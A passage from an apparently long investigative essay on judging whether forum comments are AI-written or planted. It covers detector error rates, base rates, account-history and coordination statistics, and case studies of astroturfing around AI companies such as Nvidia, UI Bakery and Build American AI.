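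A classifier also depends on its training examples. Dolezal and colleagues report that Pangram's version 3 failed to detect text from two old OpenAI models, davinci-002 and babbage-002. Few people use those models now, but text from a new model can also be harder to detect. EditLens's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.904 to 0.850 when Thai and colleagues tested it on a model left out of its training.

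Many researchers avoid the shortest texts. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, scored almost a million LinkedIn posts with EditLens but excluded those under 50 words because they contain too little text for the detector. Dolezal and colleagues used only paragraphs of at least 100 words for their survey of websites. Many forum comments are shorter than either limit, so a moderator can learn little about them from the published accuracy figures.

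### Reworded and edited text

Asking a model to reword AI text does little to hide it from EditLens. When Thai and colleagues ran 412 AI-written texts through one more round of AI editing, the average EditLens score fell by 0.05. The same treatment raised the score of human texts by 0.38. Rewording by a person works better. When experts edited AI-written texts by hand, the score dropped in 88.9% of cases, by 0.33 on average.

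Some companies sell "humanizers", programs that disguise AI text. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collected their claims of evading detection, along with detector makers' own accuracy claims, such as 99.98% for Pangram and 99.76% for GPTZero. The two sets of claims can't both be right, and neither is independent. The tests on Reddit text don't settle the matter, because Ibrahim and Zaki prompted their models normally and warn that text engineered to fool detectors could behave differently.

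Detectors have more trouble with human comments that AI has edited. In Thai and colleagues' test, EditLens sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-written with 90.2% accuracy, against 74.7% for GPTZero and 73.0% for the version of Pangram available at the time. The comparison favours EditLens, because its developers drew the test from the same collection as its training data, but EditLens still did worst on the AI-edited texts. Light corrections are the hardest to detect. Of nine editing commands in the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores.

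AI editing leaves some traces. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often. But the pattern was less consistent than in text that a model wrote from scratch.

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both detectors label texts "AI", "mixed" or "human", and they almost never labeled these essays "AI". Counting "mixed" as AI use raised Pangram's false positive rate sharply. For GPTZero, counting "mixed" and also accepting low-confidence results raised it about tenfold. A moderator can therefore trust an "AI" label much more than a "mixed" one. This is a problem for Hacker News, which bans AI-edited comments as well as generated ones.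 Some peer review policies instead allow AI polishing but forbid AI-written reviews, and *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) concludes that nobody can enforce them yet.

Watermarking would avoid some of this guesswork. A model's developer adjusts how the model picks words so that its output contains a hidden statistical pattern, which matching software can find later. But Dolezal and colleagues consider text watermarks easy to get around, and anyone running an open model on their own computer can leave the watermark out. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, report that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool, saying that it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers of English.

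### Two detectors on the same pages

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* ran 62,370 web pages through two of Pangram's detectors, the commercial Pangram 3.3 and a free version built on EditLens called Open Pangram. They agreed on 96% of pages, largely because the great majority showed no sign of AI and neither detector flagged them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

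If the two detectors flagged equal shares of pages, Pew's two figures imply that each flagged roughly 5.4% of pages, with 3.4% flagged by both. Each would then have cleared more than a third of the pages that the other flagged. The two detectors come from one company and use related methods, so detectors from different makers might well disagree more.

Open Pangram also flagged about 1% of pages collected before ChatGPT's release, which were almost certainly written by people, while Pangram 3.3 flagged very few. In early 2021, Open Pangram's rate was 1.09% on .com addresses and 0.57% on .edu addresses. In their Pew essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) treat the results as a way to follow trends across large collections and warn that detectors sometimes get individual documents wrong.

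### Writers whom detectors wrongly flag

Detectors may wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. The best-known evidence is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, which found that several popular detectors of the time were more likely to flag texts by non-native speakers of English. One was OpenAI's 2019 detector for text from GPT-2, an ancestor of ChatGPT. Non-native writers often use more predictable words, and statistical detectors treat predictability as a sign of AI. According to Chambers and Kelley, Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, replied that it found a significant gap only in texts below its 300-word minimum. Most forum comments are shorter than that, so the reply offers little reassurance about them.

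Chambers and Kelley ran the same 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from subreddits for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut every post to 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and the researchers couldn't verify which writers were autistic. Some posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few flags may have been correct.

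Both studies concern old detectors, so they don't establish whether the current versions of Pangram or GPTZero have the same bias. Wu and colleagues found higher average EditLens scores for LinkedIn users in Brazil (0.589), Pakistan (0.519) and India (0.513) than in the United States (0.492) and Britain (0.480). People who write in a second language may use AI more, or the detector may score their unaided English higher. Comparing posts written in each country before ChatGPT existed would help distinguish these explanations.

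### How likely a flag is to be right

The formula from the previous section applies to software as well as readers. The table uses three measured pairs of error rates, the made-up 25-word case above, and a pessimistic reading of the perfect result in *Synthetic Sources?*. I used a pessimistic reading because a detector that makes no mistakes on 200 human texts could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

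| Detector and text | True positive rate | False positive rate | Chance that a flag is right at a 5% base rate | At 20% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, 1–10 words (Dolezal and colleagues) | 62% | 35% | 8% | 31% | 64% |
| Binoculars, 11–50 words (Dolezal and colleagues) | 97% | 18% | 22% | 57% | 84% |
| Made-up detector, 25 words | 14% | 1% | 42% | 78% | 93% |
| Fast-DetectGPT, ChatGPT stories (Bao and colleagues) | 87% | 1% | 82% | 96% | 99% |
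| Pangram or GPTZero, pessimistic reading (*Synthetic Sources?*) | 100% | 1.5% | 78% | 94% | 99% |

Binoculars catches nearly all the AI comments of 11 to 50 words, but if only 5% of comments were AI-written, almost four out of five of its flags would be wrong. The made-up detector catches far fewer AI comments, but its flags are right about twice as often. When it doesn't flag a comment, the chance that the comment is AI-written falls only from 5% to 4.4%.

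How far to trust a flag from the best commercial detectors depends on their false positive rate, which small tests can't measure. If 5% of comments are AI-written, 78% of flags are correct at a false positive rate of 1.5%, and 98% are correct at 0.1%. Distinguishing between those two rates takes a test on thousands of human comments about as long as the ones being checked. The obvious source is a forum's own archive from before ChatGPT.

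### The case for detectors, and what a score leaves out

Detectors have a poor reputation among programmers. In *How much of HN is AI?*, the blogger lcamtuf argues that much of this reputation rests on outdated assumptions and misconceptions, such as the belief that detectors can only recognise AI writing if it is inhuman. A chatbot asked twice for the same essay will produce two stylistically similar ones, because it has a default voice. People also use each of that voice's mannerisms, but very few combine all of them. If that is right, a good classifier doesn't need to flag everyone who likes em dashes.

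Test results support much of this argument. The detectors responsible for the technology's bad reputation date mostly from 2019 to 2023, and independent tests in 2026 found that commercial classifiers made few or no errors on longer texts. They easily outperform the readers described in the previous section, except for the small group who use AI frequently. But the argument assumes that a comment is written in the model's default voice, and anyone planting comments has a reason to request a different one. The argument is also weaker for a two-sentence comment, which may contain none of the default voice's mannerisms.

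Chambers and Kelley point out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, while an AI-text detector returns only a label and a number, which the accused writer can't check. Running the comment through a second detector helps less than it might seem if both were trained on similar data.

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote a comment, not who posted it, who paid for it or whether the opinion is sincere. Even authorship is unclear when a comment has been translated. A customer might write an honest review of a coding tool in Polish and have a chatbot translate it into English, so the wording would be the chatbot's but the opinions would still be the customer's. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation lists AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

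## Checking an account's history and its links to other accounts

A two-sentence comment is too short for most readers or detectors to judge, but many accounts have written hundreds of comments. In 2023 the Hacker News moderator dang conceded that AI-generated comments can be hard to identify, but thought it was still possible to tell when an account regularly posts them. An account's history also provides evidence besides wording, such as when it posts and which threads it joins.

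### What each check is worth

A warning sign in an account's history has the same base-rate problem as a suspicion about a single comment. As a made-up example, suppose that 1% of the accounts praising a coding tool are planting comments, that half of those are new, and that a tenth of the honest accounts are new. Out of 1,000 accounts, 5 planters and 99 honest users would be new, so a new account would have a 4.8% chance of being a planter. That is about five times the starting 1%, but honest new users would still outnumber new planters by about 20 to 1.

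**Account age** takes seconds to check on either site. But treating new accounts as suspect wrongly catches people who have read a forum for years and register to answer one thread, as well as employees who open a throwaway account to criticise their company's AI tool. An old account is also weak evidence of a genuine user, because vendors sell them. Vijeh collected some of the advertisements in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?* A firm called REDCmts charges $9.99 for one Reddit comment and $699.99 for 100, which it says come from "real, aged accounts". Another, Soar, says it prepares accounts by hand for weeks before they first mention a brand.

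**Earlier topics** show whether an account posts about anything besides the product. Sun and colleagues, who mapped Reddit's known bots, measure how concentrated an account's posts are by squaring each subreddit's share of them and adding the squares. An account with 90% of its posts in r/ClaudeCode and 10% in one other subreddit scores 0.82, while one that divides its posts equally among ten subreddits scores 0.10. Single-topic enthusiasts and developers who keep a separate account for work also score high. An abrupt switch from cat pictures to product recommendations is more suspicious, though people change jobs and hobbies. Some users hide or wipe their histories, which makes this check impossible.

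**Posting times** can reveal a program that never sleeps. Hourly entropy, another of Sun and colleagues' measures, is 0 for an account that always posts in the same hour and 1 for one that posts equally in all 24. On the usual formula, somebody who slept for eight hours and posted evenly through the other 16 would score 0.87, which is not far from a program's score. An account with only 20 posts can't score above 0.94, so the measure needs a long history. Burstiness uses the gaps between posts:

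B = (s − m) / (s + m)

The timing of an account's posts can be scored as (s − m)/(s + m), where m is the average gap between posts and s is the standard deviation of the gaps. An account that posts exactly once an hour scores −1, random timing scores about 0, and flurries separated by long silences push the score towards 1. An odd schedule doesn't prove that an account is automated, because shift workers, insomniacs and several employees sharing one account can all have one. A program can be set to post only during office hours, and the accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on r/changemyview waited a random time before replying.

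**Replies to questions** are weaker evidence of a real person than they used to be, because a language model can answer follow-up questions fluently. An answer is stronger evidence if it contains something checkable, such as a version number and the error message that went with it. Silence is only weak evidence against an account, because plenty of honest people post and never return to the thread.

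**Repeated wording** can reveal a campaign that doesn't vary its comments. The simplest measure is the proportion of an account's posts that are unique. But repetition doesn't prove automation. *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot* (Graham and Carlon, 2026), a study of the mass posting of a mushroom emoji on Reddit, points out that people also post repetitively by hand. Repetition doesn't prove dishonesty either, since a company's support staff may paste the same honest answer many times. A campaign that has a language model reword each comment will have no exact duplicates, so an analyst has to look for a shared structure or sales argument instead.

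**Overlap with other accounts** means that the same accounts keep appearing in the same places. Sun and colleagues calculate the overlap between two accounts by taking the smaller of their post counts in each subreddit and adding these up. If one account has 10 posts in one subreddit and 2 in another, and a second account has 4 and 6 in the same subreddits, their overlap is 4 + 2 = 6. Two strangers who both post in r/ClaudeCode every evening will have a large overlap, so this number means little without an estimate of how much overlap to expect by chance.

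Warning signs are seldom independent, so adding them up can greatly overstate the evidence against an account. Three independent signs, each five times as common among planters, would raise the 1% in the example to 4.8%, then 20%, then 56%. But a newcomer has a young account, little karma, few topics and perhaps no replies, all for the same reason, and someone who counts these as four signs will be far too confident. PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* quotes a moderator who worries about becoming "punitive" towards people with no malicious intent. The article also reports that some operators pay real people to post, and those people would pass every test for automation.

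### Reddit's known bots and the fate of Botometer

Software can combine such checks into one score. The best-known example was Botometer, a public tool that Yang, Ferrara and Menczer (2022) described in a tutorial for researchers. It fetched an account's data from Twitter and scored the account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bot-like behaviour.

In June 2024, Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe) replaced Botometer with Botometer X. According to OSoMe's *Botometer X Python API*, the new version looks up bot scores based on data collected before June 2023, so it has no archived score for an account opened since then. Users can calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's *Botometer Pro Api*. Neither option was designed for Reddit or Hacker News.

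Wang, Lin and Wang (2026) argue in *TRACE-Bot* that bots driven by language models adapt both their wording and their behaviour to resemble people, and their detector combines evidence from both. OSoMe's *Open Source* page now lists datasets and detection models for AI-powered bots.

The catalogue of Reddit bots by Sun and colleagues shows how varied even openly automated accounts are. They calculated 33 measures for each bot, kept the 23 most informative and used software to group bots with similar values. Some of the 18 resulting types focus on a subject, such as programming, politics or adult content. Others have a function, such as moderation, or a habit, such as posting only when a user types a command. The groups are not sharply separated, scoring 0.245 on a measure where 1 means perfectly distinct groups.

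The number of active bots peaked during the COVID-19 pandemic and began to fall in early 2022, more than a year before Reddit started charging for access to its data. Conversational bots were most active in late 2020 and early 2021. Many ran on GPT-2 and imitated the users of particular subreddits for readers who knew they were bots.

Sun and colleagues warn that the decline may not mean less automation, since language models may have made bots harder for users to recognise and label. They present the catalogue as a way to study whole populations, not to judge individual accounts. Some known bots specialise in one subreddit, while others post across hundreds, so no single profile would identify them all. A disguised bot would presumably be built to avoid any profile that people had learned to recognise.

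### The "coding at 60" post

The Hacker News post that overgard found suspicious in March 2026 shows how far public evidence goes in a single case. In the short post, "Tell HN: I'm 60 years old. Claude Code has re-ignited a passion", shannoncc looked forward to retirement, remembered the thrill of old Microsoft tools such as Visual Basic 6, and said Claude Code had brought back the same energy and was cutting into sleep. An early copy shows that the post had 149 points after three hours. A month later it had 1,086.

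The reasons to suspect that the post was planted are that the account was new, its name contains "cc" (the initials of Claude Code), and the poster didn't take part in the discussion. A user called dudewhocodes also thought the score was an anomaly for a post of a few sentences with no link, and noticed that many of the replies were enthusiastic but didn't support their claims. Anthropic would benefit from such a post on a site full of programmers.

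One piece of evidence against planting is that a reader called uberman admitted upvoting the post without reading it. Uberman, an older programmer not yet 60, had related to the title alone. Another user suggested that emotional titles often get votes this way, and the replies fit that explanation. One person, aged 50, had given up coding and called tools like Claude Code "the ultimate cheat code". Another, in their 60s and retiring that summer, wrote that AI agents had taken away most of the satisfaction. A long argument followed about whether the pleasure of programming lies in writing code or in getting a finished system to work. Many older programmers evidently wanted to have this discussion, whoever started it.

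The "cc" in the account's name is weak evidence that Anthropic was behind it. One commenter asked why Anthropic would mark its accounts this way if it were running a large operation. A careless contractor might, so the question doesn't rule out a planted account. But someone who registered specifically to praise Claude Code might choose the same letters, and they could also be the poster's initials. The new account and the silence after posting are similarly ambiguous, because someone who doesn't normally post on the site is more likely to have a new account and to leave after posting.

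There is also a selection effect. Overgard noticed this post because it looked odd, and a site that receives as many posts as Hacker News will sometimes get an honest one with several odd features.

Real readers can upvote a planted post, so uberman's vote is evidence that some of the support was genuine, but not that the post was. Without the staff's private records, there is enough public evidence to justify some suspicion, but not to claim that somebody planted the post, let alone that Anthropic did.

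### Measuring coordination

A campaign usually needs several accounts to do similar things, and that similarity may be visible even if each account looks ordinary. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) describes a general method for finding it. The analyst first guesses what suspicious behaviour would look like, such as several accounts repeatedly recommending the same tool in the same threads. The analyst then lists which accounts did what, links accounts that did the same things, and gives more similar pairs stronger links. Finally, the analyst looks for clusters of strongly linked accounts and examines them.

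The same approach works on posts instead of accounts. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, describes studies that linked stock symbols that appeared in the same tweets and found suspicious clusters, which investigators later connected to manipulation.

Deciding how much similarity is too much is the hard part. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, first give rare items more weight than popular ones:

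weight = ln(1 + N / n)

An item's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. The researchers worked with shared links, hashtags and retweets on Twitter, but on a forum the item could be a thread. Among 1,000 accounts, a thread in which 500 commented gets a weight of 1.10, and one in which four commented gets 5.53. Each account then has a list of numbers, one per thread, each equal to the account's comment count in that thread times the thread's weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 0 if they have no threads in common and 1 if their lists are proportional.

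Suppose two accounts each comment once in the popular thread and once in a four-person thread. If their four-person threads are different, their similarity is 0.04. If they comment in the same four-person thread, and one of them also comments in a second small thread, their similarity is 0.71.

Even a similarity of 0.71 may be unremarkable if both accounts post constantly. Silva and colleagues estimate how similar two accounts would be by chance, given how active they are and how popular each item is. They draw items at random 100,000 times for accounts with the same activity levels, and count how often the random similarity equals or exceeds the real one. If it does so 499 times, the p-value is 500 / 100,001, or about 0.005. In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts both had a similarity of about 0.74. Chance would produce that much similarity less than 1% of the time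 for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the busier pair.

An analyst who tests enough pairs of accounts will find some that look suspicious by chance. A forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so a 1% significance cut-off could flag almost 5,000 of them even if nobody were cooperating. Silva and colleagues don't correct for this, but multiply the p-values across types of behaviour and across partners, and use the result only to rank accounts.

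The method was tested on nine sets of Twitter accounts that platforms had attributed to state-linked operations, mixed with ordinary accounts that had posted about related topics. On average, the best version ranked a campaign account as more suspicious than an ordinary one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was nearly perfect on operations in Venezuela and Cuba but scored only 34% on one Iranian operation, where the ordinary accounts tended to look more suspicious than the campaign accounts.

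The method also needs enough posts from each account. Accounts had to have at least ten relevant posts to be included, among other conditions, and only 124 of the 699 accounts in a Chinese operation qualified. The method would miss a company that has 50 accounts each praise its product once. It also does not distinguish a paid campaign from enthusiasts who follow the same newsletter or friends who support one another's projects.

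### Brand recommendations in knife forums

Vijeh's 2026 study applies the comparison with chance to product recommendations. Vijeh runs New Knife Day, a website for knife collectors, and acknowledges an interest in Reddit's knife forums being worth reading. AI drafted the article from Vijeh's outline and analysis records, and Vijeh edited it.

The data consist of 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits, and software identified the brands mentioned in each one. Vijeh took the 987 people who had written at least ten comments and scored them by how often they named a brand. Those who always named the same brand got extra weight, because the vendors sell repeated mentions of a single brand. The top 5%, or 49 accounts, formed the suspicious group.

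Vijeh then tested whether these accounts were unusually active in threads where somebody wanted advice on what to buy. To estimate what chance would produce, Vijeh left every brand mention in its thread and shuffled the account names among the mentions 1,000 times. This kept each account's number of mentions the same but removed any tendency to post in buying threads. By chance, the 49 accounts would have written 7.9% of the 1,471 brand mentions in those threads, or about 116. They actually wrote 11.3%, or about 166, which is roughly one extra mention per account. The difference was much larger for one brand of chef's knife, where the group wrote 31% of the mentions and about 8% was expected.

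Vijeh's software originally collected comments soon after each post appeared, before most of the recommendations arrived. In that smaller sample, with about 800 mentions in buying threads, the group's share was 7.6%, against 7.1% expected. The excess appeared only after Vijeh collected the later comments on 3,607 older posts. An analyst who finds no concentration in a small sample therefore can't conclude that a forum is clean. The 31% figure needs more caution than the overall one, because anybody who examines many brands will find some that stand out by chance.

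Vijeh's study shows that a few accounts made a disproportionate share of the knife recommendations, but not that anyone paid them. Those accounts were about 4.5 years old and had posted across 66 subreddits, the same as a comparison group. Cheap, recently created accounts should have had short histories that were mostly about knives, so a campaign using such accounts is less likely, but the histories don't exclude one using the aged accounts that vendors advertise. Vijeh notes that devoted fans, a manufacturer's employees posting in their own time, or regulars from a brand's own subreddit would produce the same concentration. Readers can recompute the figures for buying threads from the published data, but not the comparison of account histories, because Vijeh withheld the usernames.

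The same test would suit threads about which coding agent to use. For the Codex praise on r/ClaudeCode that worried Altman, researchers would count the accounts that wrote it and check whether those accounts appeared in such threads more often than their other activity predicts. The result would be harder to interpret because real users who have just switched tools may talk about little else for weeks.

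### The UI Bakery posts

GreenFlux's *Agentic Astroturfing Hits Reddit, UI Bakery Campaign Discovered* reports a more suspicious pattern in posts about UI Bakery, which makes software for building companies' internal tools. GreenFlux found that the top five Reddit posts mentioning it over one month all came from similar accounts. The accounts were usually three to six months old and had earned roughly 500 to 2,000 karma from a few low-effort posts, typically cat pictures or British memes, before posting about UI Bakery. Each product post also named a competitor, often as something that hadn't worked for the writer. GreenFlux had seen other accounts like these, some of which had since been banned.

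Five similar histories are much stronger evidence than one. If one honest poster in ten had such a history, the chance that five independent posters all did would be 1 in 100,000. But the one in ten is a guess. GreenFlux also described the pattern after seeing the accounts, so any such calculation overstates the evidence. A fairer test would fix the description first and then count how many accounts posting about competing products fit it.

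GreenFlux also had ChatGPT analyse the posts' wording, and ChatGPT reported that nearly every post opened with a frustration, made it sound more serious, dismissed a competitor, introduced UI Bakery as a discovery and ended with an invitation to discuss. This is weaker evidence, because many sincere recommendations also move from a problem to a failed attempt to a solution. The accounts' histories don't establish whether a program or a person ran them, although the article calls them bots.

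The investigator, Petty, may have had an interest in the result. Petty founded GreenFlux and lists a job at Appsmith, one of the competitors named in the posts. According to GreenFlux's website, its founder joined Appsmith in 2022 and later led its developer relations team. UI Bakery's *Top 9 Appsmith alternative platforms to consider in 2025* describes UI Bakery as Appsmith's leading competitor. *GREENFLUX PORTFOLIO* lists a later job at another software company, Handsontable, so Petty may have left Appsmith before the article on the investigation appeared. That article doesn't mention Petty's connection to Appsmith.

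GreenFlux's competing interest doesn't make the screenshots false, and anyone could have checked the accounts while they were still public. But that interest may have affected which company GreenFlux investigated, and the article includes no similar search for posts praising Appsmith. GreenFlux doesn't accuse UI Bakery itself, and suggests that a contractor or a misguided junior employee might be responsible. Finding out who paid would require evidence from outside the posts, such as a contract or an admission.

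## Finding out who is behind planted comments about AI companies

GreenFlux could show that the accounts praising UI Bakery had suspiciously similar histories, but not who had paid for the posts, if anyone had. The person running an account may work for an agency, and managers at the company that hired the agency may not know what methods it uses. Tracing a planted comment to the company it helps therefore requires evidence for each of these links, even after the accounts are proven fake.

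### What counts as proof of a sponsor

Payment records are usually the best evidence, because they can identify the client, the contractor and the price. In 2024 The New York Times cited documents indicating that an Israeli ministry had allocated about $2 million to an online campaign and hired Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, to run it. Hundreds of fake accounts on Facebook, Instagram and X posted AI-generated comments aimed at American lawmakers, Arab News reported. Without the documents, an investigator might have established that the accounts were fake and favoured Israel, but not who was behind them, because many people and organisations favour Israel.

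An admission can be good evidence of who is behind planted comments if the person making it was in a position to know. Its scope matters, since a company may admit that a contractor planted comments but deny that anyone at the company knew. A leaked brief (the instructions sent to people being recruited to post) shows what somebody wanted them to write and sometimes the fee, but not which later posts came from people who accepted the offer. Technical traces, such as tracking links or a website's code, usually lead to the agency that built the system. An agency has many clients, so the traces may not identify which one was responsible.

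The weakest argument, and a very common one on forums, is that a company must be behind a comment because the comment helps it. Suppose that sponsors planted 1% of the comments defending Nvidia, which makes most AI chips. The honest comments help Nvidia too, so noticing that a comment helps Nvidia leaves the chance that it was planted at 1%.

Similar wording is better evidence, but it doesn't prove payment either, because influencers can get the same talking points from a lobbyist or from one another without being paid. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, saw a hint of a coordinated effort in suspicious similarities among posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

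Careful investigators say how confident they are about who ran a campaign and leave open what they can't determine. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 50 fake X profiles that were running an AI-assisted campaign about Iran, and concluded that the operator was "most likely" an Israeli government entity or a private subcontractor working closely with one.

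Many of the findings about AI companies come from investigations that Johnston publishes in Model Republic. Johnston also runs The Midas Project, which *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* (Tom's Hardware) calls an AI safety nonprofit. Such a group has more reason to look for hidden promotion by the AI industry than by the industry's critics, so its investigations are a poor guide to which side does more of it. Other people can check much of its evidence, which consists of archived posts, public code and link redirects.

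### The accounts that defended Nvidia

In November 2026, Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* described a network of more than 400 apparent sockpuppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Johnston believes the network has spent years promoting messages for various clients. It began supporting Nvidia in November 2025 and has since posted thousands of times, mainly against export controls, which limit which AI chips American companies may sell to China. The accounts also played down chip smuggling and attacked Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

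The accounts posed as ordinary people, including day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist. X listed about 80% of them as based in the United States, but warned that the location might be inaccurate for nearly all of these. This suggests that they used a VPN or proxy, but it is weak evidence because many honest users do too. Their replies were more unusual. Dozens of the accounts replied more than 100 times in total to Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who argues for export controls. One account posted the same reply to a member of Congress three times in eight minutes. After the Financial Times reported on an alleged relationship between a Chinese spy and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, six accounts defended Huang in nearly the same words.

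The network's support for the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war, is more revealing. A sincere Nvidia shareholder might argue with McGuire every week, but it is hard to see why hundreds of apparently unconnected Americans would share strong views on both chip exports and a Sudanese militia. An operator running the accounts for several clients would explain the overlap.

Model Republic traces the network to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have gone out of business. Even if that is right, the operation's client is still unknown. An Nvidia spokesperson told The Midas Project that the company had recently learned of the accounts and was still trying to find their source. An investor, a lobbying contractor or a foreign government could also have wanted chip sales to continue.

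This case at least touches Reddit, but the posts concerned trade policy and Nvidia's reputation. They weren't reviews by supposed customers.

### Build American AI and the false critic

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums but must report its donors. It opposes candidates who want to regulate AI. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that the super PAC had raised at least $50 million from donors including the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna. Its sister organisation, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. Federal filings show that Leading the Future had given the nonprofit $500,000 by the end of 2025.

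Build American AI claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. According to Google and Meta data, by early March 2026 it had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that collected sign-ups, a little over a dollar per name. Most of the supporters are probably real people, but they may not have known what they were joining. One ad told viewers that "Congress must act now", while the group's template letter asked legislators to clear away unnecessary regulations. Build American AI did not address Transformer's questions. Transformer notes that the other side also presents its backing in a flattering way. Public First Action, which wants stricter rules, says it is fighting "Big Tech", but its only disclosed donor is Anthropic.

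The filings show money moving from donors to the super PAC and then to the nonprofit, but not what the nonprofit's contractors did with it. Part of the answer came from an email that a reporter named Michael Chen sent in April 2026 to Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, with loaded questions for a news site called The Wire by Acutus. Johnston could find no such reporter. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* describes how Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through the AI-text detector Pangram, which classified 69% as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly AI-generated.

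The site's code was better evidence than the detector. It contained a button labelled "Generate Story Draft" and a box for background information for the AI to use. Timestamps showed that whoever ran the site typically worked through all the problems the AI reviewer flagged in 44 seconds and published ten seconds later. The AI reviewer had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway.

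The code showed how Acutus worked but not who paid for it. Model Republic also found links to Targeted Victory, a firm that it places at the centre of the operations of Leading the Future, a super PAC. Leading the Future replied on X that it hadn't known about the platform, that an outside vendor appeared to have used it, and that it had stopped working with the vendor. Obsolete, a newsletter by a journalist critical of the AI industry, reprints the statement.

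Johnston then worked with Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, to investigate two anonymous X accounts that appeared to be on opposite sides of the argument. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who fear AI. "John Doomer" pretended to be one of those people and posted threatening material, including a picture of an assault rifle in response to a warning about AI. Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete.

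The rifle post appeared two weeks before somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that industry figures, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed "doomers" and their rhetoric for the attack. There is no sign that the attacker had seen the account, but anyone collecting examples of violent language from AI's critics could have included posts by a fake critic.

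Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns against large technology companies, says in its headline that the super PAC funded the posts. The text is more cautious, describing the accounts as "tied to people connected to" the super PAC. It adds that almost the only people amplifying them were the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon and the super PAC's affiliates, including its co-leader Josh Vlasto. People repost things they find funny or agree with, so the reposts show sympathy but not payment or control.

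OpenAI denies any part in this. A spokesperson told Lorenz that the company had no corporate affiliation with either organisation and had given them no funding or other support. OpenAI describes the $25 million that Brockman, its president, donated to the super PAC as a personal matter. Lehane told WIRED that he had helped set up the super PAC but took no part in its daily decisions. In June 2026, however, Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a Transformer reporter, according to Obsolete. Leamer was well placed to know, but he may have been referring loosely to Brockman's donation. OpenAI repeated its denial.

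Obsolete concludes that OpenAI's leaders deliberately keep layers between the company and dirty tricks done on its behalf. The donation and Lehane's early role are well documented, but Obsolete infers that the distancing is deliberate, partly from Lehane's similar work for the cryptocurrency industry.

A false critic distorts a discussion in the opposite direction from a false fan. Suppose a thread has 60 favourable comments and 40 critical ones, and ten in each group are planted. The honest comments are 50 to 30, or 62.5% favourable, which is close to the 60% a reader would count. A reader who removes the ten false fans but misses the ten false critics gets 50 to 40, or 55.6%, which is a worse estimate. If the false critics are also unusually vicious, honest critics may look worse by association, which counting comments can't measure.

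David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, made the opposite accusation, attributing public dislike of the technology to a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Wealthy donors such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz do fund AI safety groups. But funding an organisation that argues openly for its views isn't the same as planting comments, and it doesn't show that people who dislike AI are insincere. Sacks has since launched his own AI super PAC.

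The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, prompted conspiracy theories. Obsolete argues that no astroturfing campaign could get 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have a better image. This is some evidence against the theories, but real people can also spread a planted message. A better reason to doubt them is that Coxon made the claim under a real name and gave up a job to do it.

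### Influencers and tracking links

The evidence that Build American AI offered influencers money is unusually direct, because one of the people approached was Lorenz, who wrote about it for WIRED in May 2026. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's progress in AI as a threat. According to the article, as quoted by Obsolete, a staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign, said the aim was to subtly shift public debate. This establishes the client, the agency, the message and a price, but not how many influencers accepted or whether a particular video about China came from one of them.

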